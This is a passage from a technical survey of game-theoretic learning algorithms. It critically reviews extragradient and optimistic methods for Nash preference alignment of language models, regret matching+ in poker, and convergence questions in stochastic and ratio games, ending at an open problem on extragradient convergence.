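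The same paper introduced Nash-MD, a form of mirror descent whose last iterate converges to the equilibrium of a regularised game. This game penalises each player by β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of its policy from a fixed reference model.

Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, use EG for this regularised game. Let θ be the model's logits, the numbers whose exponentials are proportional to the probabilities of the responses. One step is

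trial logits = (1 − ηβ)θ + ηβθ_ref + η·(win rates against the current policy),

new logits = (1 − ηβ)θ + ηβθ_ref + η·(win rates against the trial policy).

The win rates form a vector with one entry per response. With exact win rates, the divergence from the regularised equilibrium to the last iterate shrinks at least as fast as (1 − ηβ)^T. Reaching a gap of ε in the original game takes about 1/ε steps, with β set in proportion to ε.

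The theorem covers only very small steps, since it requires the step size η to be at most 1/(β + 2n + 1), where n is the number of possible responses. With 100 responses and β = 0.01, the bound on the divergence halves only about every 14,000 steps. A language model has far more possible responses, so the theorem gives almost no useful guarantee for training one. The exact method also needs responses drawn uniformly from all possibilities, most of which are gibberish. Zhou and colleagues approximate this by sampling from the model at a high temperature, which makes its choices more random.

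The EGPO experiments measured the duality gap only in small simulated games. The logarithm of EGPO's regularised gap fell linearly, as the theorem predicts, and its advantage was largest at β = 0.01, the weakest regularisation shown. For larger β, plain mirror descent did about as well. This makes sense because the penalty adds curvature, and with enough curvature even GDA converges. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) proves a last-iterate guarantee for mirror descent in the regularised game with a carefully chosen step size. If the payoffs are close enough to a sum of separate terms for the two responses, the players can even move directly to a regularised best response at every step.

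### Win rates and the duality gap

For the language-model test, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, and used another fine-tuned copy as the judge. They trained for ten epochs and kept each method's two best checkpoints by win rate against the reference model. MPO is an earlier method with a last-iterate guarantee in the regularised game.

| Method | Best win rate against the reference | Win rates against EGPO |
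|---|---|---|
| EGPO | 77.4% | – |
| Nash-MD | 72.9% | 44.0–46.7% |
| Mirror descent | 72.8% | 42.1–43.6% |
| MPO | 71.9% | 46.9–49.4% |

The win rates against the reference model, in the first column, are weak evidence of convergence to equilibrium. In the example with A, B and C, suppose the reference model always answers B. A model that always answers A beats it two thirds of the time, but loses just as often to an opponent that always answers C. The equilibrium policy, which picks each answer with probability one third, wins only half the time against the reference, so it scores lower than the always-A model even though it is less exploitable. The results show a mild case of this: MPO has a lower win rate against the reference than Nash-MD does, but beats Nash-MD head to head.

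Head-to-head results are more informative, because any opponent that beats a policy gives a lower bound on its gap. In a symmetric game, the gap is twice the best opponent's win rate, minus one. One of the mirror-descent checkpoints lost to EGPO 57.9% of the time, so its gap in the game without the penalty is at least 0.158. None of the other methods beat EGPO, but an opponent outside the table might, so the results give no upper bound on EGPO's gap. They also don't test the last iterate, because EGPO's selected checkpoints came from epochs 5 and 8.

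Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, trained larger models with an optimistic method called ONPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline, ONPO raised the win rate of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to 42.8%, compared with 35.3% for INPO, the best competing method. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 48.6% and 44.2%. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user queries, ONPO scored higher with Mistral (29.7% against 25.3%) but slightly lower with Llama (36.4% against 37.0%).

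ONPO differs from INPO both in using optimistic rather than ordinary mirror descent and in not regularising its game towards a reference model, and either difference could explain the results. The evaluation again uses a fixed opponent, and its judge, GPT-4, is not the one whose preferences defined the training game. Zhang and colleagues also prove a 1/T bound for the average policy but deploy the last policy.

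The ranking of methods can change when researchers measure the gap. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on random preference matrices, representing policies as probability tables in games with 10 responses and as neural networks in games with 100. OMWU's gap fell at a linear rate in the small games and was the lowest in the larger ones. For the regularised methods, the gap stopped shrinking at a level that depended on β. ONPO did not converge even after an extensive search for good settings.

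ONPO has to solve an inner optimisation problem at every update, and Chen and colleagues allowed it only ten gradient steps each time. They say more steps might have helped, but the methods with inner problems already took 3 to 10 times as long to run as the others. So the experiment tests ONPO as one might implement it with limited compute, not the exact algorithm.

Chen and colleagues also prove a linear rate for OMWU in these games after an initial phase, without assuming a unique equilibrium. Their bounds depend polynomially, not exponentially, on the smallest equilibrium probability. However, they assume that some equilibrium gives every response positive probability. This is implausible for a language model, since gibberish that loses to every sensible answer has probability zero in any equilibrium. They did not have the resources to test OMWU on a language model.

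Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, report a less favourable result for EG. They trained neural policies on a synthetic game in which preferences depend on a randomly drawn context, and measured how much a best-responding opponent could gain in the regularised game. Over 25 runs, EGPO's trial step was not enough to stabilise training. Their own method, Nash Prox, did best. It penalises the model for moving away from a slowly updated copy of itself, and so approximates each proximal point step with many gradient steps instead of EG's two.

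In the language-model test, with a 4-billion-parameter model and a larger model as judge, Nash Prox beat a method without this extra penalty 56% of the time. The test did not include EGPO because each configuration of its existing code would take an estimated 1,000 GPU-hours or so. The synthetic result is therefore better evidence about EG, and suggests that success with small probability tables may not carry over to neural networks.

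All these experiments treat a conversation as a single prompt and response. Zhang and colleagues describe an extension to several turns, in which each answer changes the state of the conversation and the judge compares only the final states. They leave its implementation to future work. Learning over several turns requires estimating each answer's long-term value, a familiar problem in multi-agent reinforcement learning.

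### Regret matching⁺

In poker, by contrast, researchers can compute the gap, and the leading algorithm is neither EG nor OG. In regret matching⁺ (RM⁺), which needs no step size, each player keeps a score for every action. After each round, the player adds to each score how much better that action would have done than the mixture the player used, then sets negative scores to zero. In the next round, the player chooses each action with probability proportional to its score.

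*Last-Iterate Convergence Properties of Regret Matching Algorithms in Games* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2023) reports that every successful attempt to solve an extremely large poker game had used algorithms based on RM⁺. The standard guarantee applies to the average iterate, whose gap falls like 1/√T. Poker researchers have sometimes found that the last iterate performs even better than the average, but it can diverge in rock-paper-scissors.

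Cai and colleagues tested it on a game with three actions per player, in which the first player pays the second according to

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 3 | −4 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The game's only equilibrium is (1/12, 1/12, 5/6) for the first player and (1/3, 5/12, 1/4) for the second. After 100,000 steps of RM⁺, the gap was still around 0.1. Letting the players take turns did not fix this, and neither did predicting the next loss from the last one, as OG does. Combining the two gave fast convergence on this game, but without a proof.

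Trouble arises partly because the strategies depend only on the ratios of the scores. When the scores are near zero, a tiny change can switch a player from one action to another. For example, (0.001, 0) and (0, 0.001) are almost the same pair of scores but produce opposite pure strategies. The operator that drives the scores is therefore not Lipschitz, so a prediction based on the last round can be badly wrong.

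The repair keeps the sum of each player's scores at one or more, which makes the operator Lipschitz. EG on this operator gives extragradient RM⁺, and OG gives smooth predictive RM⁺. The operator still isn't monotone, but it satisfies the Minty condition. To see this, let the players' scores be z = (Rx, Qy), where x and y are their strategies and R and Q are the sums of the scores. The operator is

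F(z) = (Ay − (x·Ay)1, −Aᵀx + (x·Ay)1),

where 1 is a vector of ones. Its inner product with z is zero, because a player's average regret against its own mixture is zero. Taking z* = (x*, y*), an equilibrium, leaves

⟨F(z), z − z*⟩ = x·Ay* − x*·Ay.

The first term is at least the value of the game and the second at most that value, so the difference is never negative.

By studying the geometry of the limit points, Cai and colleagues proved that the strategies of both algorithms converge to one equilibrium, which the Minty condition alone doesn't ensure. The best iterate has a gap of order 1/√T. If the algorithm restarts whenever the distance between successive iterates has halved, the last iterate converges at a linear rate. Tests on four matrix games, including small versions of poker and the card game Goofspiel, agreed with the theory.

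With the repair, both algorithms need a step size, and extragradient RM⁺, like EG, no longer guarantees low regret against an arbitrary opponent. The proofs cover only matrix games, whereas full-scale poker solvers run a separate copy of RM⁺ at every decision point, and what a player gains at one point depends on how both players act at later ones.

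## Stochastic games and independent learners

In a stochastic game, each round takes place in one of several states, and the players' actions determine both the current payment and the next state. Shapley defined the model in *Stochastic Games* (1953). According to Solan and Vieille's *Stochastic games* (2015), it was the first general dynamic model of a game.

### The model and Shapley's theorem

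A two-player zero-sum stochastic game has finitely many states and actions. In each state s, both players observe s and simultaneously choose actions a and b. The second player then receives R(s, a, b), the first receives −R(s, a, b), and the game moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a, b). These probabilities sum to less than one over s′, and the game stops with the remaining probability. Let ζ > 0 be the smallest stopping probability over all states and action pairs. The game then lasts at most 1/ζ rounds on average.

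Many papers instead let the game run forever and multiply a payment t rounds ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below one. Raghavan notes in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Single-Controller and Perfect Information Stochastic Games* that Shapley used stopping probabilities and that the analysis is equivalent. A discount factor of γ has the same effect as a stopping probability of 1 − γ in every round.

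A stationary policy assigns a mixed strategy to each state, which the player uses at every visit to that state regardless of what happened before. The value V(x, y) is the expected total payment when the players use stationary policies x and y and the starting state is drawn from a fixed distribution ρ. Shapley proved that V has a saddle point (x*, y*) in stationary policies, and that neither player could do better by using a policy with memory.

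This doesn't follow from von Neumann's theorem, because V is generally not convex-concave. Shapley's proof also gives an algorithm. Given an estimate v(s′) of the value of continuing from each state s′, state s becomes a matrix game with entries R(s, a, b) + Σ P(s′ | s, a, b)v(s′), and the value of that game is the new estimate for s. Changing every entry of a matrix game by at most δ changes its value by at most δ, and the old estimates have a total weight of at most 1 − ζ, so each update multiplies the largest error by at most 1 − ζ. The estimates therefore converge to a unique limit, and the equilibrium strategies of the matrix games at that limit are the policies x* and y*.

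An example adapted from Raghavan has one state and two actions for each player. If both players choose action 1, the first pays the second 3. If both choose action 2, the first pays the second 1. In either case they play again with probability ½. If their choices differ, nobody pays and the game stops. The matrix game has 3 + v/2 and 1 + v/2 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Starting from v = 0, the updates give 0.75, 0.977 and 1.043, and they converge to (2√13 − 4)/3 ≈ 1.070. At equilibrium each player chooses action 1 with probability 0.303. The value is irrational although all the payoffs and probabilities are rational, which cannot happen in a matrix game, so no finite sequence of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions can solve this game exactly.

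### Why averaging policies fails

In the same game, let q be the second player's probability of action 1. If the first player always chooses action 1, the value V is 6q/(2 − q). This is 0 at q = 0 and 6 at q = 1, but 2 at q = ½, below the mean of those two values, 3. Because the second player maximises, the averaging argument needs V to be concave in q. Here V is convex because q affects both the payment in each round and the chance of another round, so its effects compound.

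The average policies can then fail to be an equilibrium even if neither player has any regret. Suppose the first player uses its equilibrium policy in every episode (one run of the game, from start to stop), while the second chooses action 1 throughout 36.1% of the episodes and action 2 throughout the rest. The second player has no regret because every policy earns it 1.070 against the equilibrium policy. The first has none because no other fixed policy would have given it a smaller loss against this mix of episodes. In a convex-concave game, the average policies would therefore be an equilibrium. Here, however, the second player's average policy chooses action 1 with probability 0.361 instead of the equilibrium probability of 0.303. It earns only 0.938 against a first player who always chooses action 2, so the duality gap of the averages is 1.070 − 0.938 = 0.132.

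Drawing one of the past policies at random for each episode isn't a safe substitute. After the first payoff, the first player would know which of the two policies it was facing and could stop the game by choosing the other action. It would lose only 0.639 on average by starting with action 2. Stochastic games therefore give a stronger reason to want the players' current policies to converge.

### What an independent learner observes

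Shapley's algorithm needs the complete rules of the game. In *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021) ask whether two players can find an equilibrium without knowing the rules or seeing each other's actions. In their protocol, each player chooses a policy before every episode, then observes the states, its own actions and the rewards. Each player's private memory can hold only a fixed number of past episodes and parameter vectors.

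Without the memory limit, the players could follow a prearranged sequence of actions, reconstruct the whole game from the results and then each solve it privately. Daskalakis and colleagues admit that the limit is hard to define precisely, but their algorithm clearly satisfies it, since each player stores a single parameter vector.

If the opponent's policy never changed, an independent learner would face an ordinary Markov decision process (the one-player version of a stochastic game), for which many reinforcement learning algorithms converge. But Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2022), in *Independent learning in stochastic games*, stress that an opponent who is also learning makes the environment non-stationary. What a player learned earlier about an action may no longer be true, and the guarantees for one-player algorithms no longer apply.

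Strongly independent players also cannot rely on an agreement to play different roles, such as one using a smaller step size or exploring less. Both players would need to know their roles before they start, and they cannot learn them from the protocol. Two copies of the same program, or two strangers, cannot tell which role each should take. EG requires an agreement on trial rounds but not on roles.

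### Cycling when both players respond at once

Condon (1990), in *On Algorithms for Simple Stochastic Games*, studied games in which only one player moves in each state and payments occur only at the end. Daskalakis and colleagues report that natural forms of independent learning can cycle even in these games, and even if each player knows the exact value of its actions against the opponent's current policy. Play can cycle when both players run policy iteration, switching to the actions that look best given the current values, or when both compute full best responses in every episode. But play converges if one player runs policy iteration while the other computes a best response each time.

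The same contrast appears in older algorithms for computing equilibria. The Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak algorithm of 1969 solves the matrix game in each state for the current estimate v, then replaces v by the value of the resulting pair of policies. It can cycle in a game with one state:

| | Second player: action 1 | Second player: action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First player: action 1 | pays 3, continues with probability ¾ | pays 2, continues with probability ¾ |
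| First player: action 2 | pays 6, continues with probability ¼ | pays 1, continues with probability ¾ |

If the estimate v is 12, the matrix game has rows (12, 11) and (9, 10), and both players choose action 2 at its equilibrium. Playing this pair until the game stops is worth 1/(¼) = 4, so the next estimate is 4. The rows are then (6, 5) and (7, 4), both players choose action 1, and playing this pair until the game stops is worth 3/(¼) = 12. The estimate alternates between 12 and 4 forever, although the true value is 8.

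The Hoffman–Karp algorithm takes only one player's policy from the matrix game and has the other player respond optimally to it. At v = 12 the first player again chooses action 2. The second player's best response is action 1, which gives a value of 6/(¾) = 8, and the algorithm has found the equilibrium. However, computing a full best response at every step is slow.

Raghavan cites tests by Breton on random games with 15 states and 15 actions per state, in which the Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak algorithm was the fastest whenever it converged. Filar and Tolwinski published a modified version in 1991 and claimed to prove that it converges. Badger, Huang and Petrik (2025), in *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs*, show that the modified version can also loop forever, even in small games, and mention several other incorrect convergence proofs for related algorithms.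 Convergence on random games is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm converges on every stochastic game.

### Gradient dominance

Daskalakis and colleagues study players who adjust their policies by gradient steps. Since V isn't convex in x, such a player might in principle get stuck at a policy that no small change improves but that is far from a best response. They prove that this can't happen, provided a quantity C is finite. For any policies x and y,

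V(x, y) − min over x′ of V(x′, y) ≤ (C/ζ) · max over x̄ of ⟨∇ₓV(x, y), x − x̄⟩.

The left-hand side is how much the first player could gain by best-responding. The maximum on the right is the largest first-order gain from moving towards any policy x̄. If no direction gives a first-order gain, the right-hand side is zero and x is a best response. This property is called gradient dominance, and it also holds for the second player. In the example adapted from Raghavan, 6q/(2 − q) has the wrong curvature for averaging, but it is increasing on [0, 1], so gradient ascent still reaches the best response.

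In the proof, both sides become sums over states. Let g(s) be the most the first player could save by changing its action once in state s and then returning to its current policy x. The total saving from a best response x′ is at most the sum of g(s) times the expected number of visits to s under x′. The first-order gain is the same sum with expected visits counted under x, so the two sums can differ only because the two policies visit states at different rates.

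That difference can be large. Suppose a reward lies at the end of a corridor of 20 states, and in each state the player must choose the right one of two actions or the game stops. A player who chooses at random reaches the reward less than once in a million episodes, so the gradient for the last states is almost zero even if the reward is large. Starting some episodes near the end of the corridor solves the problem.

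The constant C, the minimax mismatch coefficient, measures how well ρ covers the important states. For a given opponent policy, the mismatch of a best response is the largest ratio, over all states, of the share of time it spends in a state to the probability of starting there. If there are several best responses, the smallest mismatch is used. C is the worst case over all opponent policies and both players. With S states and a uniform starting distribution, C is at most S. It is infinite if every best response to some opponent policy visits a state where no episode starts.

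States that only bad policies reach don't affect C. Daskalakis and colleagues give a five-state game in which one state is never a starting state and can be reached only if both players choose actions that no best response uses, so C is finite. Concentrability, an older measure, considers all pairs of policies and is infinite in this game.

If each player's objective satisfies gradient dominance and neither player can improve locally, their policies form a Nash equilibrium. This doesn't guarantee that gradient play converges to one. Matching pennies also satisfies gradient dominance, yet the iterates of GDA with equal step sizes don't converge.

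### One slow player and one fast player

The remedy of Daskalakis and colleagues is two-timescale GDA, in which the first player uses a much smaller step size than the second:

new x = P(x − ηₓĝₓ), new y = P(y + η_yĝ_y), with ηₓ much smaller than η_y.

Each player estimates its own gradient from one episode with REINFORCE, a standard method in reinforcement learning. The estimate ĝₓ is the total payment in the episode times the sum, over all rounds, of the gradient of the log-probability that x gave to the chosen action. This estimate is correct on average. The player can compute it alone because the probability of an episode is a product of both players' action probabilities and the game's transition probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum in which only the player's own terms depend on x.

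The estimate becomes very noisy when a player takes an action it rarely uses, because the gradient of that action's log-probability is then large. The players therefore choose a uniformly random action with some small probability, which bounds the variance by a constant divided by that probability.

For a target accuracy ε, the theorem sets ηₓ to order ε^10.5 and η_y to order ε⁶. The slow player explores with probability of order ε, and the fast player with probability of order ε². Let Φ(x) be the maximum of V(x, y) over y, which is the first player's worst-case expected loss when using x. After enough episodes, the average of the expected values of Φ(x₁), …, Φ(x_N) exceeds the value of the game by at most ε. The number of episodes required is polynomial in 1/ε, 1/ζ, C and the numbers of states and actions. This was the first such guarantee for independent policy gradients in stochastic games.

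The proof shows that the fast player's policy is usually close to a best response. Let G measure the fast player's remaining incentive to move. Each of its steps raises V by about η_yG², while the slow player's move can lower V by order ηₓ and the noise can lower it by order η_y². Since V is bounded, the average of G² over a long run is at most of order ηₓ/η_y + η_y. Both terms are small when η_y is small and ηₓ is much smaller than η_y. By gradient dominance, a small G means that V(x, y) is close to Φ(x). The full proof applies the same argument to a smoothed version of V.

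The slow player then approximately descends Φ. This resembles Condon's convergent case and the Hoffman–Karp algorithm, except that the other player reaches a best response through many small steps. Because Φ can have kinks, the proof tracks a smoothed version of Φ, whose slope must be of order ε.

The same calculation gives the exponents in the step sizes. The average squared slope is of the same order as the fast player's shortfall, Φ(x) − V(x, y), so the shortfall must be of order ε². The shortfall is of order G, so G² must be of order ε⁴. With noise of constant size, this requires η_y of order ε⁴ and ηₓ of order ε⁸. The fast player's exploration adds to its shortfall, so the exploration must also be of order ε². This raises the variance of the player's gradient estimate to order 1/ε² and lowers η_y to order ε⁶. Noise of typical size 1/√ε in the slow player's estimate then lowers ηₓ to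 order ε^10.5.

The bound on the number of episodes grows like 1/ε^12.5, so halving the error ε multiplies the bound by about 5,800. It also grows like 1/ζ^48.5, so halving the smallest stopping probability ζ multiplies it by about 4 × 10¹⁴. Daskalakis and colleagues did not try to optimise these exponents and expect that they can be improved. The current bound shows that polynomially many episodes are enough, but it does not give a practical estimate of the training time.

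### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem covers only the slow player. Matching pennies, written as f(x, y) = xy with x and y between −1 and 1, shows why. With exact gradients, ηₓ = 0.001 and η_y = 0.1, the players end up circling the equilibrium on a flattened ellipse. The slow player's x stays within about √(ηₓ/η_y) = 0.1 of zero, so its probability of heads stays between about 0.45 and 0.55. The fast player swings from always playing heads to always playing tails and back about once every 630 steps. Its policy is a good response to the slow player's current policy, but an opponent who knew it could exploit it heavily most of the time. Getting good policies for both players requires a second run with the roles exchanged.

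The bound also limits only the average error of the policies in a run. Because it averages errors rather than policies, it doesn't need convexity. A policy picked at random from the run has an expected error of at most ε, but the last policy may be worse. The step sizes depend on ε, so the theorem doesn't show that the error goes to zero in a single run with fixed step sizes.

Finally, the players have to agree in advance which of them uses the smaller step size, so they are independent but not strongly independent. The theorem doesn't apply if both use the same step size. Daskalakis and colleagues therefore leave open whether strongly independent players can reach an equilibrium with gradient updates of this kind. Their main candidate is EG with the same step size for both players.

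## The ratio game: extragradient converges in tests where the standard proof fails

Daskalakis and colleagues tested EG with equal step sizes on single-state stochastic games, the smallest kind. Even in these games, V need not be convex-concave. With two actions per player, the strategy pairs form a square, so one can map exactly where the convergence proof works and fails.

### A stochastic game with one state

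Suppose that when the players choose actions a and b, the first pays the second R(a, b), and the game then stops with probability S(a, b). If they use mixed strategies x and y in every round, the expected payment per round is x·Ry and the stopping probability is x·Sy. If the game goes on, the players face the same situation again, so

V = x·Ry + (1 − x·Sy)V, which gives V(x, y) = (x·Ry)/(x·Sy).

The total is the expected payment per round times the average number of rounds. This is the ratio game, which goes back to John von Neumann's 1945 article on general economic equilibrium. The stopping probability x·Sy must be at least some ζ > 0 for all strategies. If every entry of S is 1, the game lasts one round and V is the payoff of an ordinary matrix game. The example adapted from Raghavan is also a ratio game, with ½ on the diagonal of S and 1 elsewhere.

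Since x·Sy is positive, V(x, y) is greater than a number v exactly when x·(R − vS)y is greater than zero. So if v is the value of the ratio game, its equilibria are those of the matrix game R − vS. Players who knew v could run EG on that matrix game, and the usual proof would apply. But they don't know v, and the gradient they follow uses the current V(x, y) in its place:

gradient of V in x = (Ry − V(x, y)·Sy)/(x·Sy).

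### How the Minty condition fails

The convergence proof for EG needs ⟨F(z), z − z*⟩ to be non-negative at every trial point. In a ratio game with equilibrium z* = (x*, y*), the gradient formula gives

⟨F(z), z − z*⟩ = a·(V(x, y) − V(x*, y)) + b·(V(x, y*) − V(x, y)),

where a = (x*·Sy)/(x·Sy) and b = (x·Sy*)/(x·Sy). *Meta-Learning in Games* (2022) derives the same weights. Each weight compares the stopping probability after one player switches to its equilibrium strategy with the current stopping probability. In a matrix game both weights are 1, so V(x, y) cancels and leaves V(x, y*) − V(x*, y), which is never negative at a saddle point. If the weights differ, a term (a − b)V(x, y) remains, and it can have either sign.

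Daskalakis and colleagues show that this term can make the product negative in a game with

R = (−1, ε; −ε, 0) and S = (s, s; 1, 1),

where a semicolon separates the rows and ε and s lie between 0 and 1. Only the first player affects how long the game lasts. Its action 2 stops the game at once, while its action 1 lets the game continue with probability 1 − s. If p and q are the two players' probabilities of action 1, then

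V = (−pq + ε(p − q))/(1 − (1 − s)p).

The equilibrium is p = q = 0. If the second player plays q = 0, V is εp/(1 − (1 − s)p), which is lowest at p = 0. If the first player plays p = 0, V is −εq, which is highest at q = 0.

Now let s = ½, ε = 0.1 and p = q = 1. The first player receives 1 per round for two rounds on average, so V = −2. Switching to p = 0 would change V to −0.1, and the second player's switching to q = 0 would change it to 0.2. The weights are a = 2 and b = 1, so the product is

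2 × (−2 + 0.1) + 1 × (0.2 + 2) = −3.8 + 2.2 = −1.6.

At this point the general formula gives (s − 1 + 2εs)/s². The first player is doing well with action 1, which pulls it away from the equilibrium, while the second player is pulled towards it. In a matrix game the second player's pull would be at least as strong as the first's. Here the first player's pull is stronger because its gradient also accounts for the longer game that action 1 brings.

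In the descent inequality for EG, this product is multiplied by −2η, so a trial point at p = q = 1 lets the bound on the squared distance to equilibrium grow by 3.2η. Smaller steps do not fix the proof, because the look-ahead lowers the bound only by an amount of order η².

For any p and q, multiplying the product by the square of the stopping probability gives

ε(p + q) − (1 − s)pq(p + 2ε).

This is negative somewhere on the square exactly when ε < (1 − s)/(2s). Near the equilibrium the first term is larger, so the condition holds there. Replacing z* with another point wouldn't help, because a Minty solution must solve the variational inequality, gradient dominance makes every such solution an equilibrium, and this game has only one equilibrium.

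### A test with the equilibrium in a corner

Daskalakis and colleagues ran EG on this game with s = 0.3, ε = 0.1 and step size η = 0.01. With these parameters, the product is negative on about 47% of the square, and it is about −7.1 at their starting point, p = q = 1. EG still converged quickly, within the 1,000 iterations they plotted.

One can prove convergence in this game without the Minty condition. The derivative of V in q is −(p + ε)/(1 − (1 − s)p), which is at most −ε for every p, so the second player always gains by lowering q. Each EG step lowers q by at least ηε/2 until it reaches zero; the factor of one half comes from the projection onto the simplex. From then on V increases in p, and the first player lowers p at least as fast as q fell. EG therefore reaches the equilibrium from any starting point within about 4/(ηε) steps. With the test's settings, this bound is 4,000 steps,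 and EG takes about 980.

The same argument works for GDA. So the game shows that EG can converge without the Minty condition, but it is a weak test of whether looking ahead helps.

The starting point also made the test easier. At p = 1 the first player would raise p further, but the boundary prevents it, so the distance to the equilibrium never rises during the run. When the run starts from p = ½ and q = 1 instead, the first player moves to p = 1 while q falls only to about 0.77, and the distance to the equilibrium rises by about 13% before it falls.

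### A test in which the players circle

The second game in the published tests is harder. Daskalakis and colleagues found it by random search and rounded its entries to

R = (−0.6, −0.3; 0.6, −0.3) and S = (0.9, 0.5; 0.8, 0.4).

At its equilibrium the first player chooses action 1 with probability 0.952 and the second with probability 0.050. Neither player has an action that is always better, so the players circle, and GDA spirals away from the equilibrium. Let u and v be the deviations of p and q from their equilibrium values. Multiplied by the square of the stopping probability, the Minty product is

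0.12·uv(u − 4v).

This is negative on only about 9% of the square. But reversing the signs of u and v reverses the sign of the product, so the condition fails at points arbitrarily close to the equilibrium.

EG also converged here, again with η = 0.01 and starting from p = q = 1, but it oscillated and was much slower. The plot covers 100,000 iterations.

Convergence is slow because neither player's objective has any curvature at this equilibrium. When only one player's strategy moves along a straight line, V is a ratio of two linear functions, and such a ratio is constant if its slope is zero anywhere, as it is here. That leaves only the interaction between the players, so to first order the game looks like a multiple of xy. Given the size of this interaction, one lap around the equilibrium should take about 540 steps, and reducing the distance to it tenfold should take about 34,000.

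This also shows why the failed condition matters little near the equilibrium. At distance r from the equilibrium, the failure can increase r² by order ηr³ per step, while the look-ahead reduces it by order η²r². When r is small compared with η, the reduction is larger, so EG converges in this game if it starts close enough.

Farther out, the distance to the equilibrium is a poor measure of progress. A better one is

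E = 0.309(u² + v²) + 0.04u³ + 0.16v³.

In continuous time the players move along curves on which E is constant. These curves are slightly distorted circles, so the distance rises and falls during each lap even though E does not change. Away from the edges of the square, a GDA step with a small η raises E by about

(η²/8)·[(0.618 + 0.24u)(∂V/∂p)² + (0.618 + 0.96v)(∂V/∂q)²],

and an EG step lowers it by about the same amount. Both coefficients in round brackets are positive on the whole square. EG thus makes progress in E even at points where it moves away from the equilibrium.

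A conserved quantity of this kind exists in every ratio game with two actions per player, because ∂V/∂p times the square of the stopping probability depends only on q, and ∂V/∂q times the same factor depends only on p. But in other two-action games, one of the coefficients can be negative on part of the unit square, where EG may raise E. With three or more actions, the two expressions no longer separate, and the construction fails. Success in the random game is therefore limited evidence about larger games.

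### Larger games and related methods

Daskalakis and colleagues also tested EG on randomly generated stochastic games with several states. They report that the results suggest EG converges whenever the stopping probability is positive, but they give no sizes, counts or rates.

*Solving Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Problems exhibiting Weak Minty Solutions* (Böhm, 2023) tested four variants of EG and OG on the same random two-action game. Some make the real step shorter than the trial step, and some adjust the step size during the run. All four converged. This makes it less likely that the original result depended on a lucky step size, but the test covers no new game.

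The largest published games come from Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Policy Gradient in Multi-Player Markov Games with a Single Controller*. They generated nine ratio games in which one player has 100 actions and the other 120, with payments and stopping probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They ran OG for 1,000 iterations with a constant step size of 0.1, and it performed about as well as a version with varying step sizes for which they can prove a guarantee. In all nine games, only the player with 100 actions affects when the game stops, so the tests don't cover games where both players do, such as the random two-action game.

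### Open Problem 1

These observations led Daskalakis and colleagues to ask, in their Open Problem 1, whether for any fixed ζ > 0, EG with a constant learning rate has last-iterate convergence in the ratio games where x·Sy is at least ζ for all strategies. Both players use the same step size and see exact gradients.

The step size η has to be constant over time but must be allowed to depend on ζ. Suppose the players repeat matching pennies and the game stops after each round with probability ζ, whatever they do. V is the matching-pennies payoff divided by ζ, and EG converges only if η < ζ/2, so no single step size works for every ζ.

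Requiring a constant step size matters because *Meta-Learning in Games* proves that, for OG, some schedule of varying step sizes, bounded away from zero, leads to an equilibrium of the ratio game. But the proof gives the players no usable way to compute that schedule.

A positive answer would make EG a strongly independent method with a guarantee for both players' current strategies, which two-timescale GDA lacks. Daskalakis and colleagues say that a proof for OG, which needs no agreed trial rounds, would be of interest for the same reason.

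Such a proof would still leave open the games with many states, and the noisy gradients that players estimate from their own episodes.

A negative answer would require some ζ for which every constant step size fails in at least one game, from at least one starting point. The clearest example would be a single game with a cycle that attracts nearby strategies in continuous time. For small η, EG follows the continuous path closely, so it would also stay near a strongly attracting cycle, however small the step size.

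Böhm shows what this looks like in a different problem, known as "Forsaken":

f(x, y) = x(y − 0.45) + φ(x) − φ(y), with φ(z) = z²/4 − z⁴/2 + z⁶/6.

It has a solution near (0.08, 0.4) and two cycles, and the cycle closer to the solution repels approaching iterates. None of the tested methods with a fixed step size of at most 1/L reached the solution, but two methods that adapt their step size did.

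This is not a counterexample to Open Problem 1, because f isn't the value of a ratio game and lacks gradient dominance. With y = 0.45, for instance, the first player can get stuck at x = 0, a local minimum far from the best response. Gradient dominance rules out such local minima, but it doesn't rule out cycles.

More runs of the same kind can't settle the question either way. Each convergent run tests only one game, starting point and step size, but a positive answer must hold for infinitely many of each. Random games may also miss the difficult cases. The small game in which the Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak algorithm cycles is also a ratio game, but EG converges there because the second player's action 1 is always better.

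A run that fails to converge is also ambiguous, because the step size may be too large or the run too short. In the random two-action game, a run stopped after 5,000 steps would have shown the iterates circling the equilibrium a few times, with little sign of convergence. Even a cycle that clearly persists at one step size would not disprove convergence without an argument that smaller steps fail too.

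## Weaker conditions that might close the gap

A proof that EG converges in stochastic games needs an inequality that holds even where the Minty condition fails. One approach allows limited violations of the Minty inequality. Another multiplies the players' gradients by weights chosen so that the inequality holds.

### A bounded failure

Diakonikolas, Daskalakis and Jordan (2020), in *Efficient Methods for Structured Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization*, ask only for a solution z* and a constant ρ ≥ 0 such that

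⟨F(z), z − z*⟩ ≥ −(ρ/2)‖F(z)‖² for every z.

This is the weak Minty condition, which reduces to the Minty condition when ρ = 0. When ρ is positive, the players may move away from z*, but the Minty inequality can fail only by a small amount where F is small.

An example from Pethick, Latafat and colleagues (2023), in *Escaping limit cycles*, shows why a look-ahead can cope with this. It is a two-player game, though not a zero-sum one, with

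F(x, y) = (gx − y, gy + x), where g = (r² − 1)(16r² − 9)/48

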